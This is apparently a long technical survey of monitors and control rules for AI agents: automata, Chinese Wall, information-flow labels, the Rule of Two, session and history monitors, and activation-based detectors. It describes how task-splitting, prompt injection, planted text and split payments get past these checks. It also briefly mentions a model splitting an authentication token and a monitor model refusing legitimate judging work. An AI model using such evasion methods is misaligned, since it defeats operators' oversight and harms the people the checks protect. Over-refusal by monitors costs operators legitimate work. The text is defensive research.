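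The same method works for the staff survey and the directory from the first section, which identify people only when someone has both. For each outside recipient, the monitor records whether the agent has sent neither document, only the survey, or only the directory. Once the agent has sent one, the monitor blocks it from sending the other to that recipient.

An operator can enforce many rules at once by running their automata side by side and allowing a step only if all of them allow it.

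### What a monitor can enforce by halting a run

Schneider proves that this kind of monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that say some bad thing never happens. If a run breaks such a rule, some finite part of the record already proves it, and nothing that happens later can repair it. In symbols, let P be the set of acceptable runs, σ a run, and σ[..i] its first i steps. P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P,

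there is an i such that σ[..i] followed by τ is outside P, for every possible continuation τ.

If a rule requires a seller to eventually deliver what a customer paid for, no finite record can prove a violation, because delivery might still come. The rule is therefore not a safety property, and halting the seller's program would only prevent the delivery. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce a deadline measured in seconds by halting the program, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

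The monitor also cannot enforce an exact ban on leaking information. Suppose an agent reads a confidential file and then sends the word "approved" to a customer. Whether this reveals anything depends on what the agent would have sent if the file had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. The three-state automaton avoids this problem by enforcing a stricter rule, which also blocks harmless emails, such as a lunch order.

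The guarantee also requires that the agent can't change the monitor's stored state and that the monitor sees every relevant step. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways of sending a message, some hidden deep in the system, and the rule works only if its definition of sending includes them all. An agent that can't send email, for example, might still be able to put text into a web request or a shared calendar.

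*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the theory to AI agents, whose actions are often irreversible. One example is a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. Some software monitors could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, then release both. A gate that must decide on each tool call before the agent continues can't do this. If it lets the payment through, it can't take the money back, and if it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have confirmed. The operator can avoid the problem by requiring the confirmation before the payment, which makes the rule a safety property.

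Ray also separates rules that a monitor can check exactly from those that depend on a judgement about content. A daily cap on transfers to each recipient needs only the amounts, the recipients and a trusted clock. A ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients needs a classifier to decide whether a text contains personal information. The monitor still doesn't have to guess the agent's intent, but the guarantee depends on the classifier's accuracy.

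### The Chinese Wall

Financial firms used rules of this kind long before AI agents existed. For example, a consultant who has seen one company's plans should not advise its competitor. In 1989, Brewer and Nash formalized this practice as an access rule called the Chinese Wall policy. The university lecture *The Chinese Wall Policy* explains its three levels: individual files, groups of files that belong to the same company, and conflict classes of competing companies, such as Ford, Chrysler and General Motors.

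A consultant may open the files of any company in a class of competing companies, but can't then open the files of the others in that class. A consultant who has read Ford's files can't read General Motors' files, but can still choose any bank. Each file is permitted until the consultant opens a competitor's, so a fixed list of permissions can't express the rule. The monitor has to store which company each consultant chose in each class.

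Limits on reading are not enough to keep competitors' information separate. Suppose one agent works for Ford and a bank, and another works for General Motors and the same bank. If the first agent copies Ford's plans into the bank's folder, the second can read them there, although neither agent has opened a competitor's files. The original policy prevents this by severely restricting writing. According to Kessler's *On the Chinese Wall Model* (1992), a user could get write access to only one object, and only early in the system's life. Kessler's alternative adds restrictions as information moves, so once Ford's plans are in the bank's folder, that folder would also conflict with General Motors' files.

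*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes similar walls for a personal assistant that talks to several people. The assistant originally had one memory for all conversations, so health details from a private chat could come up when a manager asked about scheduling. The researchers replaced it with four agents, one for each kind of relationship, which share no files and can communicate only through a channel with written rules. A language model checks that replies through this channel don't reveal why the user is unavailable, so this part of the wall depends on the model's judgement.

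### Separation of duty

Separation of duty prevents any one party from completing every part of a sensitive task. For example, one employee enters a supplier's invoice and another approves the payment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes the rule in its catalogue of security controls. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites that catalogue and applies the rule to AI agents.

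The simplest version of such a rule forbids giving any agent permission both to enter and to approve invoices, so a stateless check can enforce it. A more flexible version lets an agent enter some invoices and approve others, but not approve an invoice it entered. The monitor then has to store which agent entered each invoice.

Dividing a task among agents doesn't by itself make it safer, since the attackers behind the Hephaestus toolkit also divided their work this way. Separation of duty protects a company only if the approving agent has enough information to notice a problem and is free to refuse. That agent should receive the order and the delivery record along with the invoice. The rule should also apply to the people who instruct the agents, since one person could otherwise direct both.

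### Rules about the order of tool calls

Several systems now enforce such rules on AI agents. *VIGIL* (2026) can require a check before an action, require an agent to meet an obligation before releasing a file, and ban particular data flows. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a monitor that records each tool call and its result, and checks whether the next call would break a rule. For example, if the agent tries to open an account before verifying the customer's identity, the monitor rejects the call and sends the agent the reason.

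*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested five general rules on recorded runs. The rules required approval before an agent deletes something, turns off a protection, makes a payment, exports data, or changes a device or setting. They flagged the final call in 71.8% of the 483 attacks in the STAC recordings, where a series of harmless-looking tool calls leads to a harmful one. They also flagged 29.3% of 123 harmless runs from a different test set, AgentDojo.

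These figures provide little evidence about the value of memory. The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every payment or export they recognised, and a keyword list would have produced the same verdicts. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. A fair test would need recordings that show who approved what and when.

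The approvals also have to be genuine. In one STAC attack, the agent called a confirmation tool just before deleting data, and the monitor counted this call as approval and raised no alarm. Kekatos and colleagues found a similar weakness in a rule that checks where a payment's destination came from. A single planted line of text defeated a simple version of the rule in 94% to 99% of the runs that the rule would otherwise have flagged. A stricter version accepted a destination only if it came from the proper lookup, which stopped the attack without flagging more harmless runs.

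### Labels that follow data through tool calls

The three-state automaton blocks all outside messages once the agent has read a confidential file. Information-flow control is more precise because it attaches labels to the data itself. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers describe FIDES, a system that uses two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and an integrity label records whether it came from a trusted source.

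When an agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result z gets the stricter label of each kind:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y), and z is trusted only if x and y both are.

If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one document, and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both. FIDES can block a message if any recipient is not on the list of readers. It can also block a consequential action, such as a payment, if untrusted data influenced the decision to take it.

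Labels work well against someone who divides a confidential file into small pieces, because every piece inherits the file's label. They would also have helped against the OpenAI model that split an authentication token, because both fragments would have kept the token's label if the system tracked data through the program the model wrote.

The drawback is that restrictive labels spread. A language model's output could depend on anything it has read, so a cautious system has to treat everything the agent writes after reading one untrusted email as untrusted. FIDES reduces this problem by hiding such data from the model that plans the work. The planner sees only a placeholder, such as "email 1", and can forward the email without reading it. A separate model without tools can summarise the hidden text or answer a question about it. If the answer can only be yes or no, it carries at most one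 bit, and the operator may decide that this is too little to hijack the agent.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) works in a similar way. According to *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), one model turns the user's request into a program before seeing any outside data, and another reads untrusted text but can't change the program. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and every tool has a policy that checks these records before each call. This allows more detailed rules than simple labels do, but a mistake in one tool's policy can leave a gap. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the programs use a restricted form of Python, which makes it hard to work out in advance where data could flow.

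FIDES doesn't track everything an observer could infer. If an agent reads a confidential merger decision and books a public meeting room only if the merger is going ahead, the booking reveals the decision without copying any confidential text. Preventing this would require blocking almost every publicly visible action after the agent reads a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

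### Measured security and lost work

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which contains 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The attacks are prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in an email, a web page or other data the agent reads. Without protection, 152 attacks succeeded. With label checks, the count was zero after the researchers corrected cases that AgentDojo had misjudged. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent, using GPT-4o, completed when nobody was attacking it.

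| Tasks | No checks | Label checks only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The average falls from 84% to 42% with label checks alone, and hiding data raises it to 50%. Travel is the exception because many travel tools are safe to use with untrusted data and the model handled placeholders poorly, though a stronger model, o1, used them better. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss for systems such as FIDES and CaMeL at up to 30%.

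Much of the lost work is unavoidable under these rules. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how a prompt injection works. The user wants the agent to follow the instructions in the first case but not the second, but the labels are the same in both.

The perfect security score applies only to outside attackers. FIDES, CaMeL and their successors are designed on the assumption that the user is honest. When the user splits a harmful task, every instruction comes from a trusted source, so the integrity check passes. The confidentiality check can still stop the user from sending data to someone who isn't allowed to read it, but only if the operator applies it to every message. The policy that Kolluri and colleagues use lets a message through if its recipients are allowed to read the data *or* if nothing untrusted influenced the decision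 to send it. A user's direct order meets the second condition, so the message goes through whoever the recipients are.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Labelling all of a company's data is a large job. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler rule, which says that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
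- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" requires human approval or another reliable check when an agent needs to process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally, all in the same session. Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The attack fails if the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, has no access to the real inbox, or can't write to new recipients without approval.

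The operator can choose in advance which two properties the agent may have, or a monitor can record which ones the agent has used and block the third. With a monitor, as with the Chinese Wall, the agent's early choices are unrestricted but limit its later ones. Meta also allows some one-way switches within a session, such as searching the web and then permanently turning off outside communication before opening internal files.

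Meta published no measurements of how many attacks the rule stops or how much useful work it prevents. The rule clearly restricts some products, though. An assistant that reads strangers' emails, searches old messages and sends replies needs all three properties, so the rule doesn't let it run unattended.

The rule offers little protection against a user who splits a harmful action into permitted steps. An agent that takes only trusted input but can access private data and communicate externally has only two of the properties, yet it could send the staff survey and then the directory. Meta notes that the rule does not cover agent mistakes or excessive permissions.

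Counting by session can also miss attacks that span several sessions. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that saves the details of an invoice on Monday, including an attacker's account number, and pays it on Tuesday. If the agent treats its saved notes as trustworthy, Tuesday's session appears to contain no untrusted input. Their system, SPA, therefore stores the labels with the data. It also makes a full plan for each request before using any tool, and rejects the whole plan if any part would break a label rule.

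In their tests, SPA reduced successful attacks to 0.0% on the ordinary AgentDojo tasks and 0.2% on versions spread over several requests. With the label checks turned off, the rates were still only 0.4% and 0.3%, because planning in advance had already stopped most attacks. The checks cut the share of completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0% on the ordinary tasks and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the multi-request versions. The attacks also tested the handling of stored data only weakly, as Girrens and Wang acknowledge, so the checks could help more against an attacker who targets the agent's memory.

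### Combinations that the rules miss

All these systems catch only combinations that someone thought to forbid. A company with 100 internal reports has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, and nobody will review them all. Conflict classes reduce the number to review when the dangerous combinations follow a simple pattern, as with competing companies, but most harmful tasks have no such pattern.

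Labels do not solve this problem, because they treat a combination as no more sensitive than its parts. If an outside researcher may read both the staff survey and the directory, the researcher is also on the list of readers for the two documents together, so the label check allows the agent to send both. Information-flow control can stop an agent from leaking a secret in pieces, but it can't detect a secret that exists only when harmless pieces are combined, so a written rule about the pair is still needed.

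Even a written rule stops working once the data has left the system. If the agent sends the survey to one researcher and the directory to another, a rule that checks each recipient separately allows both, and the researchers can combine the survey and directory later. FIDES assumes that only the sender and recipients of an email have read it, although any of them may have forwarded it.

Data can also lose its label when it leaves the system and a user enters it again. FIDES normally treats the user's own messages as public and trusted, so if a person copies a confidential answer into a new conversation, it is no longer labeled confidential. The operator's best chance to check is before the first release, while the label is still attached.

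### Exceptions and narrower permissions

A person can approve an action that the rules would block. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests made label systems look worse than they are by comparing an agent that never asks for help with one that has unlimited human supervision. They instead counted how many approvals an agent needed to complete the AgentDojo tasks. With the model o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals over the whole set. With label checks, the agent asked only when an action broke a rule, which reduced the average to 32.4. FIDES reduced it to 18.8.

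Their own system, PRUDENTIA, gives the agent the rules so that it can take them into account when planning. With another model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals where FIDES needed 36.8, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data, such as an email containing ten tasks, instead of approving each of the ten tool calls. But if the user overlooks something in that email, all ten calls go ahead.

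The study assumes that people approve legitimate actions and stop every attack, but the paid testers in Anthropic's test missed most of the dangerous commands. People might be more careful if they received fewer requests, but Kolluri and colleagues did not test this. For confidential data, PRUDENTIA requests approval for each release separately, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. To help reviewers catch splitting, the request would also need to show what the recipient already has, because a reviewer who sees only the staff directory has no reason to refuse it.

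Another way to handle spreading labels is to contain them. *APPA* (2026) lets an agent create a temporary copy of itself to read restricted or untrusted material. The copy takes on the restrictive labels and returns its result in a fixed format, while the original agent keeps its own labels. A hijacked copy can still return a false answer that fits the format. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers still need principled rules for when a system may safely relax a label.

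Operators can also prevent many combinations by giving an agent only the permissions its current task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid login does not determine which actions an agent may take. Costa and colleagues tested a simple way to limit permissions, in which a language model removes unneeded tools before the task begins. This reduced successful attacks from 152 to 20 without any labels.

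If an agent can access only the documents its task requires, one that books travel can't open the staff survey or combine it with anything. But permissions that reset with each task have the same weakness as risk scores that reset. A user can request the survey in one task and the directory in another, and each request will seem to justify access to one document. To prevent this, the monitor has to keep a record across tasks of what it has released and to whom.

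## Monitors that read a whole session or user history

Written rules catch only the combinations of steps that someone thought of in advance. A language model that reads what an agent has already done could recognise a harmful combination that nobody listed, such as opening a staff survey and then the directory that identifies the people in it. How well this works depends on how much of the record the model reads and in what form, because long records take more computation to process and are harder to judge.

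### What the monitor can read

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, and each step adds 500 tokens to the record. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models read.) The table compares five ways of presenting this record to a monitor while the agent is working. The comparison is based on blocks of ten steps, a summary or ledger of 1,000 tokens, and a list of the 30 most suspicious steps.

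| Input | What the operator stores | What the monitor judges | Tokens read per step | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | Every step | The whole run so far | 500 at first, 100,000 by the end | Details buried in a long text |
| Separate windows | The current block of ten steps | Each block alone | 500 on average | Combinations that span two blocks |
| Running summary | A short text, rewritten after each step | The summary and the new step | 1,500 | Details that seemed unimportant at the time |
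| Ledger of facts | Chosen facts, such as payments and recipients | The facts in the ledger | 1,500 | Facts that nobody chose to record |
| Most suspicious steps | The 30 steps with the highest scores | Those 30 steps together | Up to 15,500 | Steps that look harmless alone |

The full record contains all the evidence, but the cost of rereading it grows with the square of the run's length. For n steps of L tokens each, the monitor reads

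L × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens in total. That is about 10 million here, compared with 300,000 for a running summary. Operators can reduce the cost by reusing the model's calculations for the part of the record that has not changed. They can also check the run once at the end, which takes only 100,000 tokens, but by then any harm has already happened.

Reading complete records can be expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR, which investigated the incident, spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence, or about $300 per transcript.

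Non-overlapping windows take the least compute, but they miss most split actions. If two relevant steps fall at random places in a 200-step run, the chance that they share a ten-step window is 4.5%. Overlapping windows help when the steps are close together.

Summaries can also lose evidence. After the agent sends the staff survey, a summary might record only that the agent sent a personnel document to a researcher. When the agent later sends the directory, the monitor no longer has the detail that makes the pair harmful. A ledger that lists every document and its recipient would keep that detail. A list of suspicious steps might omit both documents, because each looks ordinary alone.

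Reading the full record is practical when sessions are short. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) tests image generators with picture stories whose hateful meaning emerges only over several images. A monitor read all the user's inputs in order before the system made each new picture, which requires the provider to keep the whole session. It achieved high recall with very low false positive rates, both when users only wrote prompts and when they supplied images.

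### Ledgers for long records

The full record becomes less useful as it grows. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Paranoid Monitors* with a simulated agent that reads a user's email to work out what she owes her friends, then pays them. They added irrelevant email and file searches until some runs exceeded 50,000 tokens.

Each harmful run contained one of four violations. In one, the agent paid an address that differed from the correct one by a single letter. In another, it replaced a prohibited transfer of $9,500 with three payments of $3,100, separated by harmless messages. The other two were paying the wrong person and using money from the wrong budget. Each harmful run was paired with a harmless run that differed only in the violation.

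The monitor rated each run from 1 to 5 for suspicion. Yang and colleagues measured how well it distinguished the two groups by calculating the suspicion gap:

Δ = average score of harmful runs − average score of harmless runs.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the full record, the gap fell to almost zero in runs above 50,000 tokens. Much of the problem was false suspicion of harmless runs, which standard monitors could even rate as more suspicious than harmful ones when the records were long. The decline was sharpest for the altered address and the split payments, where the monitor had to connect widely separated pieces of evidence.

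The ledger monitor uses two models. The first reads the full record and lists the relevant facts in neutral language. The second reads only this list and gives the suspicion score. In the longest runs, the gap was above 1.5 for most types of violation.

This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the ledger. Yang and colleagues gave the first model separate instructions for extracting the facts relevant to each violation. The full-record monitor had only general instructions, including that acting without explicit authorisation was not suspicious in itself. A fairer test would give both monitors the same guidance. The ledger also did not reduce the amount of reading, because the first model still processed the entire record. An operator would have to update the ledger after every step to get the lower cost in the table.

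Claude Haiku 4.5 also refused to judge the split payments in every run up to 40,000 tokens and in at least 80% of longer runs, apparently because it misclassified the task as a request to help with money laundering. An operator should therefore treat a monitor's refusal as an unresolved alert, since treating it as approval would let the payments through.

Neutral wording in the ledger prevented these refusals, but it sometimes made the payments look so ordinary that the second model gave them a low score. For additive splitting, a program could add the amounts in the ledger and compare the total with the limit, so the second model would be needed only for violations that arithmetic can't detect. The second model also has to be reasonably capable, since the weakest model tested, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little from the ledger on the more complex violations.

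### Finding the steps that matter

Even when a monitor correctly flags a run, it may not identify the right steps. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on runs averaging 24 steps. The agents made dangerous mistakes without being attacked, such as booking a hotel when the user had only asked for a comparison.

The test used F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of alerts that are correct:

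F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.3 out of 100 at deciding whether a run contained a dangerous mistake. It scored 36.1 at finding the mistakes and naming their exact type, even though the test accepted locations up to three steps off. No other model scored higher on the second task.

This weakness also matters for split actions, though these mistakes were not deliberate splitting. A verdict on the whole run is enough to stop an agent, but to undo the damage, an investigator also needs to know which payments to reverse or which recipients received the data. A ledger helps by keeping the facts behind the verdict in a short list that a person can check.

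### The Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses

All these monitors follow one run, but a user can also spread a task over many conversations so that none of them contains enough evidence to detect it. The Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (Brown et al., 2025) test whether a monitor can recognise such a user from the account's history.

The test needed questions that strong models refuse and that, as in DECOMPBENCH, are too hard for a weak model without safeguards. Existing question sets failed at least one of these conditions. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used set on hazardous subjects. HarmBench was so easy that most models scored above 80% on its chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks after a simple jailbreak.

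Brown and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more dangerous. They then filtered the results in three stages:

- They kept questions on which three capable models gave the same answer. This reduced 4,800 candidates to 4,042.
- They kept those that Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused, which left 1,227.
- They kept those that two weaker models answered wrongly in at least four of five runs. This left 50 biology questions.

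The researchers also produced a set of cybersecurity questions. Only about 1% of the original candidates survived the full process.

The 50 questions seem to measure real knowledge of biology. Across ten models, scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with general ability in biology, compared with 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions. However, the answer key relies on agreement among three models, one of which wrote the questions. If all three made the same mistake, the key would be wrong.

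To test splitting, the researchers had a small model divide each question into parts that looked harmless. A stronger model answered the parts, using up to twelve calls per attempt, and the small model combined the answers. The misuse rates in the table are the percentage of questions answered correctly. The jailbreak column shows the best result among four methods, and the splitting column shows results after the researchers trained the small model to divide questions better.

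| Model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 81.2 |

Splitting outperformed jailbreaks by the widest margin on GPT-5, which refused almost every question when asked directly. Without the extra training for the small model, the misuse rate with splitting was still 45.3%. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the parts, so its safeguards stopped about half. For models that already answered most questions directly, jailbreaks worked as well as splitting or better.

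The increase from 1.3% to 50.6% is not a measure of how much GPT-5 helped. The questions are multiple-choice, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer, so GPT-5's direct score was below what random guessing would achieve. Brown and colleagues measure the help, which they call misuse uplift, against the small model working alone:

uplift = misuse rate with the strong model − misuse rate of the weak model alone.

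The small model scored close to random guessing, so GPT-5's uplift is smaller than the 49-point difference between its two scores, though still large. With only 50 questions, a score near 50% also has a sampling error of about seven percentage points either way.

The extra knowledge came from the stronger model's answers, since splitting alone did not help. Splitting lowered accuracy on harmless questions that a model was willing to answer directly.

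### Why single prompts reveal so little

Brown and colleagues next tested whether a classifier could recognise the parts of a harmful question. They made the harmful prompts by splitting their refused questions and the harmless ones by splitting ordinary WMDP questions, so both groups had a similar form and covered related subjects.

They measured detection by AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the alarm threshold changes. It equals the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

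Llama-Guard-3-8B, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, achieved an AUC of 0.60 on split prompts and 0.71 on jailbreaks. A jailbreak still has to convey the forbidden request in some form, while each part of a split question can leave out the purpose. In a map of another model's internal activity, jailbreak prompts similarly lay close to the questions that models refuse, but split prompts lay mostly among harmless questions. Splitting a question into more parts made each part look more ordinary.

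Training the guard model on a fifth of the prompts raised AUC to 0.76 for split prompts and 0.89 for jailbreaks. These conditions favour the defender, who would rarely have examples from the attacker's method. Even so, the guard model scored a harmless prompt above a harmful one from a split question about a quarter of the time.

### The last few prompts or the most suspicious ones

A user's whole history contains more evidence, but it may be too long for a classifier to read. Brown and colleagues compared two ways of choosing what to show the classifier. Both require the provider to link all of a user's requests to one account.

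A rolling window shows the classifier the last k prompts, where k is below 100. It worked well when half of a harmful user's prompts were harmful. But ordinary requests in between can push the harmful ones out of the window.

The tuned guard model scores how harmful each new prompt looks, and the suspicious-prompt buffer keeps the user's 30 highest-scoring prompts, however old they are. A classifier then reads the buffer from most to least suspicious and decides whether the user is harmful. If so, the service denies further requests. This takes one additional model call per request, and the provider needs to store only 30 prompts per user. However, the classifier doesn't see the order in which the user sent the prompts, which can matter when later requests build on earlier answers.

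The researchers tested the buffer on simulated histories of 10 to 400 prompts. The table compares AUC for single prompts with AUC for users.

| Classifier | Single prompts | Users, with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model was worse at judging single prompts but better at recognising what several prompts had in common. The second ability is more useful here, which suggests that an operator should choose a classifier for how well it reasons over a whole buffer. However, the two columns measure different tasks, and part of the improvement would be expected just because a user's history contains much more evidence than one prompt.

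Harmless requests also reduce the share of harmful prompts in the buffer. Suppose a user has sent 400 prompts, and the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, with an AUC of 0.76. The table gives the average number of harmful prompts that each method would show the classifier.

| Share of the user's prompts that are harmful | Among the last 30 | Among the 30 most suspicious |
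|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 15 | between 26 and 27 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 | 11 |
| 1 in 50 | fewer than 1 | between 2 and 3 |

The buffer always contains more harmful prompts than the window, but when only one prompt in 50 is harmful, it consists almost entirely of false alarms. The buffer keeps the 30 highest-scoring prompts, however low their scores, so an honest user with a long history also fills it. The classifier then has to distinguish two users whose buffers look nearly the same. Brown and colleagues found that dilution raised false positives considerably for every classifier they tested.

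The histories in this test may be harder to judge than those of typical users because the harmless prompts came from WMDP, which covers subjects close to the harmful ones. Most people's requests about recipes or homework would rarely enter the buffer. The test is fairly realistic for a biology researcher, however.

An AUC of 0.86 is also less impressive when harmful users are rare. If the scores again follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with this AUC would catch about 21% of harmful users at a false positive rate of 1%. If one user in 10,000 is harmful, as in the first section's example, only about 0.2% of the alerts would point to a harmful user.

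### Checking a reply before sending it

Most of these monitors judge the user's requests, but in a conversation the harm often comes from the model's reply, because one answer can supply the last missing piece. In the Cisco Talos case of the person with nearly 2,000 Android televisions, the model began objecting repeatedly only after it had written the basic attack tool.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, designed a monitor called TurnGate for this problem. It reads the conversation so far together with the reply that the model is about to send. If q₁, q₂, … are the user's requests and r₁, r₂, … the replies, the monitor should block the reply at turn

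t* = the smallest t for which q₁, r₁, …, q_t, r_t together are enough to carry out the harmful action.

A monitor that reads the whole session can let a user explore a subject freely until a reply would complete something dangerous. Blocking earlier would turn away honest users, and blocking a turn later would be too late because the user would already have the answer.

To train and test TurnGate, Shen and colleagues built a dataset of conversations that branch from the same beginning. In each harmful conversation, a label marks the earliest reply that makes the harm possible. The dataset also contains harmless conversations that closely resemble the harmful ones, so a monitor can't succeed just by reacting to sensitive subjects. TurnGate detected hidden harmful intent substantially better than existing monitors while rarely refusing harmless conversations. It also worked on subjects, attack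 methods and models it wasn't trained on. *Defending Against Multi-Turn Distributed Intent*, a post introducing the system, reports that these multi-turn attacks succeed against current commercial models more than 96% of the time and identifies excessive refusals as the main difficulty in stopping them.

*THRD* (2026) uses less computation. It judges a reply after sending it, then adds the result to the risk score for the next turn. To save more computation, it checks replies only in some cases, such as when the request carries a medium risk or the conversation is already long. The argument for this design is that a single reply in a gradual attack rarely completes the harm. That may be true of most turns, but TurnGate is meant to catch the turn that does complete it. A delayed check is safer for replies that the service can take back, such as a draft that nobody has opened yet.

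Both designs end in a decision to block or allow. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes TrajSafe, a monitor that can also advise the model while the conversation continues. It can ask the model to add a mild safety warning, find out more about the user's purpose, leave out certain content or steer towards a safer goal, with refusal as the last resort. False alarms are therefore less disruptive for honest users, who may only have to answer a question. However, a user can give a false explanation, as in the Talos logs.

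*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) uses four separate checks rather than combining everything into one score. Before the model receives the request, three checks examine the user's intent, the claims made in the conversation and the conversation's consistency. The fourth examines the reply. An alarm from any check blocks the exchange, so strong evidence from one isn't diluted by averaging it with the others. However, each check adds its own false positives.

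### Detection from a model's internal states

Monitors normally give their verdict as text. Some newer ones instead use a language model's hidden states, or activations, which are the numbers it calculates internally while processing the record. SafeDream used them to estimate risk for its running total. Hidden states can contain information that does not appear in the model's written verdict.

In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) tested three guard models on pairs of runs in which every message and the final action were identical. The only difference was that in one run, the description of the tool that the agent called lacked information, which made the call unsafe. The guard models did no better than chance at scoring the unsafe run higher, but a simple measurement of their internal states ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. The measurement's accuracy fell close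 to chance, as it should, when the researchers made the same change to a tool that the agent never used.

Their monitor, TACIT, processes the complete record once and takes a list of numbers x from one layer of the model. It then calculates the probability that the run is unsafe:

s = σ(u · x + c).

Here u is a list of weights and c a constant, both learned from labelled runs, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The underlying model stays unchanged and writes no text, so TACIT reaches a verdict quickly. Its response time was 82% lower than that of the guard model Qwen3Guard. But it has to process the whole record, so very long runs still take a lot of computation.

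Jiao and Anderson tested TACIT on six collections of agent runs. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe runs.

| Monitor | Trained on runs from all six collections | Tested on collections left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing guard model | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| TACIT, simple version | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT, refined version | 86.2 | 65.7 |

The existing guard model was not trained on these collections for either test. Its scores differ slightly because the two tests used different sets of runs. TACIT's large lead depended on training on similar runs, and most of that lead disappeared on unfamiliar collections. The second column is the better guide for an operator who expects new kinds of splitting.

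TACIT judges a finished run. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, use internal states to estimate risk while the agent is still working. At each step, their system takes the hidden states of a separate language model that observes the run. It compares them with a set of patterns learned from earlier runs, and a small network combines the result with a running state from the previous steps. This state works like a running summary in numbers instead of words. After step t, the system estimates

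q_t = P(the whole run will be unsafe, given steps 1 to t),

and raises an alarm when q_t passes a threshold.

People labelled only whole runs as safe or unsafe, because it is often unclear which step made a run dangerous. The training therefore pushes the score down at every step of a safe run but allows it to rise gradually in an unsafe one.

On ATBench, a collection of agent runs with tools, TRACES achieved an F1 score of 86.3 on finished runs, compared with 80.7 for AgentDoG, the best existing monitor in the test. Its advantage was larger on unfinished runs. Another version of TRACES raised a measure of how well the scores separate safe from unsafe runs before the runs end from 62.9 to 82.2, where 50 means no separation.

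Monitors that better separated safe from unsafe runs did not always raise alarms earlier. The TRACES version that scored 82.2 flagged 93.9% of unsafe runs by the end, but only 47.5% before the agent had finished. The best version of AgentDoG flagged 54.5% before the agent had finished. Lowering the threshold would make TRACES raise alarms sooner but also produce more false positives.

Neither test provides much evidence about long campaigns. Wang and colleagues calculate that runs average nine steps in ATBench and about five in R-Judge, another collection that TACIT used. Harm in these collections also includes agents' mistakes and openly harmful requests, so the scores do not measure recall on split tasks.

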